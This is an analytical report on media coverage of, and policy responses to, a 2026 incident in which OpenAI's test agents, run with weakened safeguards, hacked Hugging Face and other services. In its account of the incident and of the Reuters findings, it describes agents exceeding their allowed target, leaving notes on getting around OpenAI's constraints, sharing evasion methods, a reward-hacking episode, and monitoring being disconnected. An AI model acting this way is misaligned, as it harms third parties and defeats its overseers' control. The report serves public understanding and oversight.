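| Not named | AI agent went rogue and hacked startup by itself, OpenAI reveals | AI agent | went rogue, hacked | Source of the news |
| Not named | Firm hacked by rogue OpenAI models says it is "a wake-up call" | The hacked firm | hacked | Owner of the models |
| Not named | Humanity is no longer in control of its most awesome creation | Humanity | no longer in control | None |
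| Fortune | OpenAI's models went rogue and hacked Hugging Face | OpenAI's models | went rogue, hacked | Owner of the models |
| TIME | How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model | OpenAI | lost control | Lost control |
| Associated Press | OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control | OpenAI | broke free | Source of the news |
| DW | OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup | OpenAI | went rogue, hacked | Source and owner |
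| Axios | OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models | OpenAI | caused | Source and owner |

Seven of the eight headlines name OpenAI, but most name it only as the owner of the models or as the source of the news. TIME's is the only headline that gives OpenAI a part in causing the event. Counting grammatical subjects would not show this, because OpenAI is the subject of four headlines, but its verb in three of them is "says".

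None of the headlines mentions that OpenAI had lowered the models' safeguards, although the company had disclosed this on 21 July. Cluley criticises reports of an AI "going rogue" or escaping for the same omission. Lack of space doesn't justify the omission, since "AI tested with weakened safeguards hacks startup, OpenAI says" is only nine words. An article can include what its headline omits, as Fortune's did, so a proper study would also have to code the full text.

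Five headlines contain the word "rogue", but none describes the AI as thinking, feeling, wanting or understanding. Banning only those four verbs, which the AP Stylebook's reminder lists, would not have changed any of the headlines. The words "rogue" and "broke free" make the AI sound human by suggesting a rebellious servant or an escaped prisoner.

The Columbia Journalism Review column on "going rogue" says that journalists borrow humanising language from AI companies. But they seem to have supplied "went rogue" themselves, since the phrase was not in OpenAI's statement of 21 July. DW, The Hill and one of the headlines that Cluley quotes all attributed it to the company. The Hill, for example, wrote that OpenAI had "revealed that some of its AI agents went rogue". Readers could easily take this for a confession in the company's own words.

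Critics of the wording use it too. Cluley writes that OpenAI "confirmed" that an agent went rogue, then argues that the phrase misplaces the blame. Klonick, who accuses OpenAI of turning its apology into an advertisement, called her article "The AI That Hacked Its Way Out and the Hype That Followed It". A headline alone isn't enough to show that its writer wanted to excuse the company.

### What wording cannot settle

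Counting words can show how often writers present AI as acting like a person, but not whether they are right to do so. *Who Acts, Who Knows, Who Answers?* (2026), an analysis of research on AI in higher education, sorts verbs by whether they describe doing, thinking or saying. It states that this doesn't determine whether a participant has agency in the philosophical sense.

An accurate description can still count as anthropomorphic under the rules researchers use. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) prints the instructions its researchers gave a language model for finding anthropomorphic phrases. Under these instructions, "AI creates content" counts because it presents the system as acting independently, while "AI is used to create content" is considered less anthropomorphic. The researchers also sensibly told the model not to count a phrase merely because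 AI is its grammatical subject.

That rule makes sense for describing a writer who uses a chatbot. For the July break-in, though, following it would probably mean treating "AI agents hacked Hugging Face" as anthropomorphic and preferring "OpenAI used AI agents to hack Hugging Face", which wrongly implies that somebody ordered the attack. To judge whether coverage exaggerates, researchers would have to compare each article with what investigators later established about the event, including what the people in charge did. The studies of news wording described here don't make that comparison, and they can't show what readers believe afterwards, which takes experiments.

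### Attacks by people and attacks by agents

Some reports use defensible verbs but still mislead readers by confusing two kinds of attack. In one, a criminal uses AI agents as tools. In the other, agents attack a target that nobody told them to attack, as in the Hugging Face break-in. Readers who can't tell which kind happened don't know whom to hold responsible. Police have to catch the criminals, while the company running the agents has to contain and monitor its systems to prevent attacks that nobody ordered.

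*The Rhetoric of AI Panic* (Lawson, 2026) shows how different threats can merge into one. Lawson, who has studied the American debate about cybersecurity, analyses a post that Gary Marcus published on 22 October under a headline about US banks "taking hits from AI agents". Marcus listed a report that more AI agents were getting into bank accounts, attacks in Japan that may have involved Chinese models, a Latin American "Cybercartel", and deepfakes. Lawson argues that this conflation makes the danger look bigger but also harder to respond to, because no single response fits all these problems.

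Marcus also included an attack on refrigeration systems in French supermarkets on 11 October, which he said "may have been facilitated by agents". Lawson says the page Marcus linked to as evidence did not mention AI agents. Politico had reported that experts thought the hackers had most likely used traditional methods against devices needlessly exposed to the internet. Lawson calls the phrase "may have been" strategic ambiguity because it leaves readers to make the accusation themselves.

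The Associated Press covered the same attack and said it was unclear whether AI had played any part. Within a few sentences, however, it cited Varun Chandrasekaran, a computer engineer at the University of Illinois, who said that advances in AI had contributed to an increase in security incidents. He added that an AI lab's experiment might have caused the French attack, as one had caused OpenAI's breach of an Australian health department website.

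Chandrasekaran's suggestion was possible, since the Hugging Face break-in had also looked like a criminal's work at first. But that precedent is very weak evidence about the French refrigerators, especially since experts saw signs of ordinary hacking.

Lawson's term "strategic" is also questionable because it implies that Marcus was vague on purpose. Lawson can't establish that from the text, and an honest writer who wasn't sure would also use "may". Lawson examines one post and one news story in detail, so he identifies a fault but doesn't show how common it is. Marcus is a critic of the AI companies and was arguing for broader regulation, so this kind of exaggeration doesn't have to start with a company selling something.

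News coverage can also mix imagined attacks with real ones. On 9 October Axios reported that AI companies were rehearsing for the aftermath of a major disaster, most likely a cyberattack, that they expected within six to twelve months. Lawson (2026) objects in *The Day After 2* that news media treat such scenarios as evidence of the threat. The companies' expectation is some evidence, since they know their own systems, but the rehearsal adds little to it, just as a fire drill is little evidence that a fire is likely. Reporters could avoid most of the confusion by stating, for each event, whether anyone directed the attack and how investigators know that AI was involved.

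## What readers come away believing: experiments and polls

People who complain about headlines in which an AI "goes rogue" usually assume that readers believe what the words suggest. If readers don't, the AP Stylebook's advice against giving machines human traits is mostly a matter of taste. Researchers have tested this assumption by giving similar groups different versions of a text and comparing their answers. They have used articles explaining AI, product descriptions and a story about AI-made art, but apparently not news of a real AI incident.

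### Explainers with and without humanising words

Betty Li Hou of New York University and three colleagues ran the closest test, published in June 2026 as *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* They recruited 900 people in the United States with no background in computer science and analysed the answers of the 815 who passed a reading test. Each person read three articles, seven or eight pages in all, and answered questions before and after.

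Most participants, 718 people, read neutral explainers about either language models or recommendation systems, the software that suggests films and products. For each subject the researchers prepared one version with humanising words and one without, and kept the rest of the content the same. The humanising version of one article stated that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while the plain version stated that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them".

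The other 97 people read a packet about the dangers of AI, which let the researchers check that one reading session could change anyone's mind. The packet included a New York Times article about AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's warnings, and Anthropic's study of models that blackmailed a fictional executive.

The questions covered five subjects:

- whether the user, the developer or the AI system is most responsible when AI use causes harm
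- whether people might lose control of AI
- whether AI will replace human workers, including doctors and teachers
- how much safety testing can achieve
- whether AI is good or bad for society

The humanising words made little or no immediate difference. When the researchers combined the results for the two technologies, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 of 13 measures. It was inconclusive on the other, which asked whether AI would match human teachers. The danger packet changed some views, leaving its readers with a lower opinion of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing.

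The table gives the strength of the evidence, as a Bayes factor, on the five measures most relevant to news of incidents. Hou and colleagues treat anything below 3 as inconclusive, 3 or more as moderate evidence and 10 or more as strong evidence.

| Measure | Humanising words, language models | Humanising words, both technologies | Danger packet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developer's responsibility | 4.91 for no effect | 6.36 for no effect | 3.27 for no effect |
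| AI system's responsibility | 2.82 for no effect | 7.32 for no effect | 2.21 for no effect |
| Loss of control | 1.94 for no effect | 7.14 for no effect | 1.47 for no effect |
| Safety testing | 3.08 for no effect | 7.96 for no effect | 36.87 for an effect |
| AI's effect on society | 6.64 for no effect | 8.21 for no effect | 147,324 for an effect |

### What a Bayes factor of 4.83 means

The researchers tested whether reading the danger packet changed how responsible people held the user of an AI system. The Bayes factor was 4.83 in favour of no difference over some difference. For someone who had thought both hypotheses equally likely, the odds become 4.83 to 1, or a probability of about 83% (4.83 ÷ 5.83), that the packet made no difference.

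Critics of headlines care most about whether humanising words about language models change how much responsibility people assign to the developer. The Bayes factor for this question was almost the same, at 4.91 against any effect. A critic who had been 80% sure of an effect should be about 45% sure after seeing this result.

These figures depend on how large an effect the researchers expected. They assumed that any effect would typically be around an eighth of the scale, or half a point on a five-point scale. If the real effect is much smaller, their assumption fits the data badly, and "no effect" seems better supported by comparison.

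Hou and colleagues repeated the calculation with effects half as large. The factor for developers fell from 4.91 to 2.60, which is inconclusive by their rule. For language models, the number of measures with a factor of at least 3 in favour of no effect fell from seven to two, out of 13. The study is therefore good evidence against large effects but much weaker evidence against small ones. The researchers acknowledge that a small effect could still matter if millions of people read such wording every day.

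### Whether humans might lose control

Results were inconclusive on the measure closest to a story about a rogue AI, which was how far people agreed with statements about humans losing control of AI. For language models, agreement fell by 0.29 points among those who read the humanising version and by 0.41 among those who read the plain one. Critics would expect a difference in that direction, but a gap of 0.12 points could easily be chance. The Bayes factor of 1.94 is also weak evidence of no effect, since it would move someone from even odds to only about 66% in favour of it.

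The combined figure of 7.14 looks much firmer because the small difference for recommendation systems went the other way, and averaging nearly cancelled the two out. News about AI incidents is mostly about language models, so the inconclusive figure for them is more relevant.

Agreement fell in every group, probably because people rated different, more extreme statements the second time. One was that humans may no longer be able to turn off sufficiently advanced AI.

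This makes the danger packet's effect easy to underestimate. The researchers compared its readers only with their own earlier answers and found no clear change in worry about losing control. But their agreement with that worry fell by 0.14 points, compared with 0.29 to 0.75 in the groups that read neutral explainers. The danger packet may therefore have left readers more worried than a neutral text would have, though the paper reports no test of that comparison, so the evidence is only suggestive.

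The shift in views on safety testing is still clear in the same comparison. Confidence fell by 0.32 points among readers of the danger packet and rose by 0.13 to 0.27 points in the other four groups.

The danger packet differed from the explainers in subject, sources and tone, so the experiment can't show which of these changed people's minds. But it suggests that what an article reports matters more than whether it uses verbs that usually describe people.

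### An error in the writing task

The researchers also tested whether readers pick up humanising language and use it themselves, by asking people to describe a picture of a conversation with a chatbot before and after reading. The paper reports "strong evidence" that people used more of this language after reading the danger packet, but it gives a Bayes factor of 2.671, which is usually considered weak evidence.

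That figure is inconclusive by the paper's own thresholds. It would move someone from even odds to about 73%. The appendix tables have no row for the writing task, so a reader can't tell whether the number or the description is wrong. The second picture also differed from the first, and people might have described it in more human terms regardless of what they had read.

The task showed more clearly that people who read humanising explainers about language models did not start using more humanising language than people who read the plain version. The results were about 18 times more likely if there was no difference between the groups than if there was one.

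### How far the result applies to news

Hou and colleagues deliberately used neutral explainers, so that people would react to the words and not to an argument about AI. But humanising words may influence readers more in a report that AI agents have broken into a company, because readers of a crime story are looking for someone to blame.

The participants were also unusually careful readers. They had to answer at least seven of nine questions about the articles correctly, whereas many people see only the headline of a news story. In an eight-word headline, the verb carries much of the information. And 89% of the participants had used a chatbot before, so they had probably already read and heard a lot of humanising language. One more session might not change their views much, even if years of exposure had shaped those views.

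### Trust in products

An earlier experiment, reported in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (2024), also found that humanising descriptions had no overall effect on which products people chose. Inie, Druga and colleagues invented 16 products, such as a tutoring program and a self-driving vehicle, and grouped them in pairs. The 954 participants saw a humanising description of one product in each pair and a plain description of the other, then chose which they would trust or which would work better for its users.

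Some kinds of wording did seem to matter for some products. In the first of the two studies, 57% of people said they would trust whichever recommendation system the researchers had described with words for thinking, such as "know" or "decide", and 56% said the same for personal assistants. The combination of product and wording had more influence than humanising language in general.

This result is more believable because it went against what some of the researchers might have hoped. Inie and her co-author Emily Bender argue against humanising language and later published a list of replacements for it. Still, people's choices between two imaginary products are weak evidence of how they assign blame after something goes wrong.

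### Blame and credit for AI-made art

Descriptions of the AI did change people's judgments of responsibility in a study of AI-made art. In 2018 Christie's auctioned a computer-generated portrait for $432,500. The French art collective that sold it kept the money, although it had apparently reused code by a young programmer, Robbie Barrat. Christie's and the press often described the AI as the creator.

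Epstein, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, gave people one of two versions of a story. The first described the AI as a tool used by an artist, and the second described it as an artist that took independent actions. Compared with readers of the first version, readers of the second held the AI more responsible and the human artist less, but they also held the technologist who had created the learning algorithm more responsible.

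In this study, humanising language led readers to assign less responsibility to the person who used the system and more to the person who built it. Critics of such language often fear that it absolves everyone involved. The results were similar whether the story ended with a successful auction or a fine for breaking copyright law.

OpenAI built and ran the agents that broke into Hugging Face. If "went rogue" had the same effect as the art story, it would make OpenAI look less responsible as the agents' user and more responsible as their developer. The study doesn't show which effect would be larger.

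### Why the experiments may disagree

The two versions of the art story differed in what they claimed had happened, as well as in style. One described the AI as acting independently, and readers who believe that have a reason to assign responsibility differently. Epstein and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the AI's described behaviour from that of the humanising words, whereas Hou and Inie tried to change only the words.

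The studies also asked different questions. Participants who read about the artwork judged the people in that story, while those in the 2026 study read a general explainer and then judged unrelated cases, such as a restaurant's chatbot giving a customer the wrong opening hours. Any effect would have had to carry over from the explainer to those cases. The public has also changed since 2020, and people who use chatbots every week may rely more on their own experience than on a writer's choice of verb.

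The headline "OpenAI's models went rogue" resembles the art story more than the explainers because it describes the models as doing something nobody had ordered, which was true in the July case. If the headline changed whom readers blamed, part of the change could come from correct information.

Other experiments are inconclusive. The students who read about "Dr. A.I." held it about equally responsible on average whether the story presented it as an actor or a tool. Hou and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Dorsch and Deroy in which calling a car's AI "trustworthy" instead of "reliable" made no overall difference to how people judged it. They also cite work by Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025) as a sign that stressing risks can change people's views of AI.

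### Fear of AI before July 2026

Many Americans were already afraid of AI before the July 2026 headlines about OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports an October 2025 Yahoo News/YouGov survey of 1,770 adults. In the survey, 53% thought AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, and 63% thought it was somewhat or very likely to become too advanced for humans to control.

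Figures like these vary widely between polls. Jain (2026) reports in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* that 27% of 3,008 registered voters said in early June 2026 that human extinction because of AI was likely. That is about half the October figure, although other polls found that concern was rising or steady over those months. Differences in question wording and in who took part probably explain most of the gap.

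People can also fear AI without caring much about it as an issue. In the June poll, only 6% of voters named AI as one of their top two issues. In the October survey, 85% of people who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful.

### The same questions before and after

Only polls that repeat a question can show whether opinion changed around the time of the July incident. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reported a March result, and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) repeated the question in September. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares 2023 with September 2026. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) has figures from late 2024 and August 2026.

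| Pollster | What people said | Before July 2026 | After July 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | AI will do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives | 44% (April 2025), 55% (March 2026) | 53% (September) |
| YouGov, liberals | Concerned that AI will end humanity | 42% (2023) | 61% (September) |
| YouGov, conservatives | Concerned that AI will end humanity | 45% (2023) | 44% (September) |
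| Rutgers | Angry about AI | 19% (late 2024) | 30% (August) |

Quinnipiac's polls give the most useful comparison because the last two were only six months apart. The share of respondents who expected AI to do more harm than good rose 11 points in the year before March 2026, then hardly changed over the months that included the break-in. This is evidence against the idea that the summer's alarming stories turned the public against AI in general. But the question was about daily life, and someone could become more worried about AI agents attacking companies without expecting to be harmed personally.

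It is harder to tell when fear rose among liberals. When YouGov first asked in 2023 how concerned people were that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth", 46% of all adults were at least somewhat concerned. Concern was already increasing during 2025, according to a later YouGov article. Fear did not change among conservatives, which also suggests that politics affected how people reacted to the news, or which news they saw.

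Anger rose by 11 points in the Rutgers surveys, but nearly two years passed between them. People could have become angry about jobs, schools or data centres in that time.

A poll from late September also can't separate the effect of the July break-in from the effect of September's warnings about AI. According to SmarterArticles, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned publicly on 8 September and accused both companies of acting irresponsibly. Days later, a senior safety researcher at one of the leading companies put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than one in ten. The leaders of several AI companies also called for a slowdown that month.

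Later polls may offer better comparisons, because two organisations polled people shortly before OpenAI's admission. Pew Research Center (2026) polled Americans between 22 and 28 June and found that 52% were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, compared with 50% in 2025. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers two rounds of polling, the second of which ended on 19 July, two days before the admission. If Annenberg asks the same questions again, it will have a much closer comparison than any in the table, although September's warnings will still complicate it.

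### Whether people think AI acts by itself

Most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, according to a poll that CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported on 18 September. But even after two months of stories about rogue AI, most people seemed more concerned about humans using AI to do harm. When Quinnipiac University Poll asked at the end of September which concerned them more, 52% chose this and 33% chose autonomous AI agents.

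That question made people choose, so the 52% may include many who were also very worried about agents. In the same poll, 73% were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. In October, Ortutay and Sanders (2026) reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that about eight in ten adults considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. People can hold that priority without believing that anyone is about to lose control of AI.

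Pollsters seem not to have asked whether people think reports of AI incidents are exaggerated. The closest question is from a February poll (YouGov, 2026), in which a majority said companies were investing too much in AI. Some of them may think AI is overrated, and others that it is too dangerous to build so quickly.

Some journalists see the polls as a publicity success for the AI industry. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, presents a Politico poll as a sign that the public believes AI leaders' warnings that their technology could destroy humanity. But 74% of people in Quinnipiac's September poll had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. People can still believe a warning from an executive they distrust, especially when it seems to go against the executive's interests, but a public that had simply accepted the companies' message would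 probably trust the companies more.

### Why a change of mind may be correct

Suppose a later poll found a sharp rise after July in the share of people who think an AI agent might attack a company without orders. Such an attack had just happened, so anyone who had thought it impossible ought to have changed their mind, even if critics called the rise a result of hype.

Readers of the danger packet lost some confidence in safety testing, but here too the experiment doesn't show whether they had too much confidence before or too little afterwards. Most of them took part months before a safety test led to a break-in at another company.

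To find out whether coverage exaggerates, researchers would need to ask questions with known answers. Nobody can check whether 53% or 27% is the right share of people to expect the end of humanity. But researchers could ask readers whether a person ordered the attack on Hugging Face (no), whether OpenAI had weakened the models' safeguards (yes) and whether the models copied themselves out of the company's computers (no). The answers would show whether readers exaggerate the event, for example by believing that the models are now loose on the internet, or wrongly dismiss it, for example by believing that the companies staged it.

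### The missing experiment

The experiment that would test the dispute most directly would tell people about the same incident while changing the actor and the facts separately. It could use four short reports, such as these:

| | Safeguards left out | Safeguards included |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models as the subject | OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test. | OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test for which the company had weakened their safeguards. |
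| OpenAI as the subject | OpenAI failed to stop its models from breaking into Hugging Face during a test. | OpenAI failed to stop its models from breaking into Hugging Face during a test for which it had weakened their safeguards. |

If the grammar reduces blame, readers of the top row should blame OpenAI less than readers of the bottom row. If leaving out facts reduces blame, readers of the left column should blame OpenAI less than readers of the right column, whatever the subject of the sentence. The two rows can't have exactly the same meaning, because "failed to stop" is an accusation against the company. The researchers could add "went rogue" to half the reports to test that phrase separately.

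Besides asking about blame, the researchers should ask the factual questions and repeat them two weeks later, because an impression from a headline may fade or may outlast the reader's memory of the details. They could also ask managers who buy software whether the report made them more or less likely to choose OpenAI. That would test the claim that frightening incidents work as advertising, which nobody has backed with sales figures.

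The experiment would have to be large. Suppose 50% of the readers of one row answered a factual question correctly, and 55% of the readers of the other did. Researchers would need about 1,560 people per row, or 3,100 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. That is nearly four times as many people as Hou and her colleagues had. Testing whether the wording matters less once readers know about the safeguards would take about 12,500 people in all, if the wording's effect differed by five percentage points between the columns. A study of that size would be expensive for a university, but a polling company could do it in a few large surveys.

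## What the public needs to be told, and what the reporting has led to

People who defend alarming coverage start from the point that the public can't judge an incident it hasn't heard about. Outsiders can't see what AI companies do with unreleased systems, and the law seldom requires the companies to tell them. The public therefore depends on voluntary statements and on reporters who press for more. The defenders conclude that alarming coverage is worthwhile, despite some exaggeration, if it brings out facts and gets lawmakers to act.

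### What companies do before a release

Helen Toner runs the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University. A week after OpenAI's admission, she wrote in *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time* (2026) that no existing policy on advanced AI would have required anyone to alert the public, or even a government agency.

She called the companies' internal use of their best systems an "enormous blind spot". US policy at the time focused on the release of models. *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) reported that a June executive order invited companies to give the government 30 days' access to new models before release, but explicitly created no licensing requirement. OpenAI never meant to release the prototype behind most of the July attack, so a check before release would have missed it.

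Toner's first proposal is to run the usual pre-release tests regularly, perhaps every quarter, on a company's best models. The government would learn more about what the models can do. But the July break-in happened during a test of hacking ability, so more tests would also mean more chances for an accident unless companies contained the tests better.

Another of her ideas, to borrow the practice of resident examiners from banking, fits the incident better. These are teams of regulators who work inside the offices of major banks. An examiner at OpenAI who heard about the alert of 27 June could have asked why the tests were continuing.

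The law did not require OpenAI to disclose the incident, but staying silent would have been risky once Hugging Face had called in the police. Anthropic could have kept quiet much more easily, because the two organisations its models initially reached had noticed nothing. Toner's argument is strongest for cases like Anthropic's.

### "No agency" and "only training data"

In his Platformer column, Casey Newton answered two arguments that AI agents, by their nature, give the public little reason to worry. Readers had objected to his alarm about notes that an OpenAI agent had reportedly left.

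One reader wrote that the only intent in such a case "comes from the prompt that starts the action". Newton replied that companies can be responsible for their models without fully controlling them. The later record supports Newton, because the agents' instructions limited them to one target. The prompt gave them a reason to look for a way to pass, but a plan to attack Hugging Face can't have come from it.

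Another reader said the model had merely learned from hacker stories and science fiction. Newton thought this was irrelevant, since a company under attack has no reason to care where the attacker got the idea. He added that if stories about dangerous AI can make AI dangerous, people should worry more.

This is a good answer on behalf of the victim, but anyone trying to prevent the next attack needs to know where the behaviour came from. OpenAI found that its training had rewarded some of it. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) describes an agent that was supposed to recreate a program but exploited a flaw to reach the original, copied the answer and received a reward. OpenAI can try to fix that fault in its training, even though nobody can remove every hacker story from the internet.

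### What Reuters reported first

The best evidence that reporters uncovered facts is Reuters' *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026), published within four days of OpenAI's admission. Reuters reported that OpenAI had taken days to notice the problem, although the company's statement had given the impression that it caught the problem itself. The article relied partly on anonymous sources and partly on Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, who spoke on the record.

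| What Reuters reported in July | What the later record shows |
| --- | --- |
| OpenAI realised its agent was responsible only after Hugging Face's notice of 16 July | Correct. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July |
| The companies first communicated about the hack around 20 July | Correct, although OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July |
| The agent tried to break out around 9 July | Incomplete. Agents had already reached the internet in May, and did so again on 8 July |
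| An agent left notes on how to get around OpenAI's constraints, apparently for later versions of itself | Broadly supported. Agents had shared such methods on message boards |
| One agent carried out the attack | Wrong. About 700 agents took part |

An OpenAI spokeswoman said the reporting contained "several inaccuracies" but didn't answer when Reuters asked what they were. The clearest errors in the table made the incident look smaller than it was, the opposite of what critics of hype would expect.

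Another claim, that monitoring systems had been disconnected in earlier tests, came from one person, and its wording left unclear whether an agent or an employee had disconnected them. Reuters told readers that it couldn't establish a link between these earlier events and the attack.

On 28 July Reuters reported an executive at Modal Labs as saying that OpenAI's agents had also broken into a customer's program there. He confirmed this to Axios for *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026). OpenAI updated its statement the same day to acknowledge that its models had used four accounts on four outside services.

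The timing suggests that Reuters forced the admission, but OpenAI may have updated its statement because of a detailed account of the attack that Hugging Face had published the day before. OpenAI had contributed to that account, which mentioned a break-in at an unnamed outside provider.

### What reporters can take credit for

On 24 July, OpenAI promised a full technical report but gave no date. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) includes some of the questions critics had been asking. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who had left the company, wanted a transcript and asked whether a top-level agent had known what its subordinates were doing. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research posted 13 points to explore, including whether the two models had colluded. The next day Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, called for "radical transparency", according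 to *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* (ITPro, 2026). He also asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power to build cyber defences.

The August reports answered much of this. Investigators found no top-level agent in charge of subordinates, and they found that agents running on both models had used the message board. Redwood, whose chief scientist had publicly asked questions, took part in the outside investigation. But Forlini (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's report left out the exact prompt, and the company didn't respond when she asked about it.

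Reporters revealed OpenAI's delay a month before its full report, identified Modal and publicised the critics' questions. Hugging Face, not reporters, discovered the break-in, and METR counted the agents. The most damaging details, such as the on-call staff's decision in June to let the tests continue, came from OpenAI.

Nobody can tell how much OpenAI would have published without pressure from the news coverage. It had described its first findings as "preliminary", which implied that more would follow, and Hugging Face, customers and state officials were also pressing it. Meta is a rough comparison. It faced less sustained coverage of its own incident, and it doesn't appear to have published the full account it promised. But the two cases differ in too many other ways to show that coverage was the reason OpenAI published more.

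The legal consequences are easier to document. Several state attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve internal documents, and Alabama's attorney general sent a subpoena in August, two days before the full reports came out. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September and had served a subpoena by early October, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*.

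Bonta then sued OpenAI. CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) reported in November that he blamed the attack on the company's lack of safeguards. Headlines had used the word "rogue" for four months by then, but he still held OpenAI responsible.

### Whether the wrong story leads to the wrong law

Critics of the coverage can accept all this and still object that a misleading story produces bad rules. Klonick argues that a "kill switch", a legally required means of shutting an AI system down, is meant for a machine that is too powerful. In her view, the July incident showed a more ordinary problem, in which a company switched off safeguards, contained its test badly and exposed another business to harm, with no outside oversight and no clear liability. She would require companies to report incidents, let independent auditors check how they contain their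 tests, and meet security standards for internal testing. She would also make them liable for harm to third parties.

She also warns that a bad rule is hard to remove. Her example is the law behind website cookie notices, which has survived even though people know the notices achieve little.

She is criticising the AI Kill Switch Act, which Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced in the House of Representatives on 23 July. Lieu's statement that powerful AI systems "can go rogue", reported in Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), fits her description.

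But coverage of the break-in can't have inspired the bill. The posted draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face announced anything, as Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* (2026) noted. The headline overstates this, since the sponsors introduced the bill after the breach. Moran, one of the two sponsors, had also introduced a separate AI Incident Reporting Act in late June, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026). That act already called for the first item on Klonick's list.

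The draft text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) also includes a reporting duty. A company would have 15 days after learning of a "covered incident" to report it to the Department of Homeland Security. The department could then order a response in proportion to the danger, such as limiting access or, at most, a full shutdown, and use audits or inspections to check that the company had complied. Fines would be up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. Klonick mentions the reporting duty when she describes the bill, but leaves it out when she contrasts kill switches with incident reporting.

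Gaps in the bill's text support her argument better than the contrast she draws. A covered incident must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses), but the Hugging Face break-in began inside such a test. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) adds that the bill covers systems a company offers to others, and OpenAI had not released the main model. A lawyer could answer that the draft defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and that agents running commands on Hugging Face's servers were no longer in one. A law prompted by fears of losing control should state clearly whether it covers such a case.

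A shutdown order would also have helped little in July. OpenAI could presumably have stopped its agents at any time, but it didn't know what they were doing. The draft doesn't require companies to monitor their agents, and its 15-day reporting period begins only when a company becomes aware of an incident, so companies don't have to report incidents they miss because they weren't monitoring.

A better reporting duty might have produced an earlier report. On 20 July, OpenAI linked its agents to the attack, so under a 15-day duty a report would have been due by 4 August, two weeks after the company publicly disclosed the attack. But on 27 June, OpenAI staff had already traced suspicious activity to agents in a test. If the duty had covered tests and that discovery, the report would have been due by 12 July, while agents were still inside Hugging Face. A duty triggered by what a team saw in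 late May would have required a report by mid-June, a month before the break-in.

People also drew different policy conclusions from the incident. Delangue argued for freely downloadable models without restrictions, like the one his staff had used to analyse the attack. Robert Trager of the University of Oxford told Kahn and Forlini that governments were more likely to restrict such models. The story of a powerful machine seems to have given people new reasons for policies they already favoured.

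At the end of November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu's party had just elected him to its fourth-ranking post in the House, and he wanted Congress to pass the bill before the session ended.

### Which disclosure duties exist

Toner's complaint about the law was still largely justified months later. California's law requires companies to report much larger disasters and a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury, but nobody was physically hurt in July. Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, said its failure to cover the OpenAI hack was a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

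In August, OpenAI asked the state to strengthen SB 53, the California AI safety law it had once opposed (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Three weeks later, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI might have broken the existing version. The group said the company had not published the assessments it had promised of risks such as losing control of a model (Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

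On paper, the European Union's AI Act goes further, requiring companies with the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. But the Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so it is disputed whether the July incidents are covered. GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran a small share of the attacking agents, went on general release on 9 July, during the attack, so the exemption is harder to claim for that model than for the prototype.

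| Rule | Status | Whether it covers a break-in like July's |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US executive order of June 2026 | In force, voluntary | No. It concerns access to models before release |
| California and New York reporting laws | Passed | No. It killed or injured nobody and fell far short of the catastrophes the laws describe |
| EU AI Act | In force | Disputed, because of the exemption for research and testing |
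| AI Kill Switch Act | In committee | Doubtful, because it excludes structured testing |

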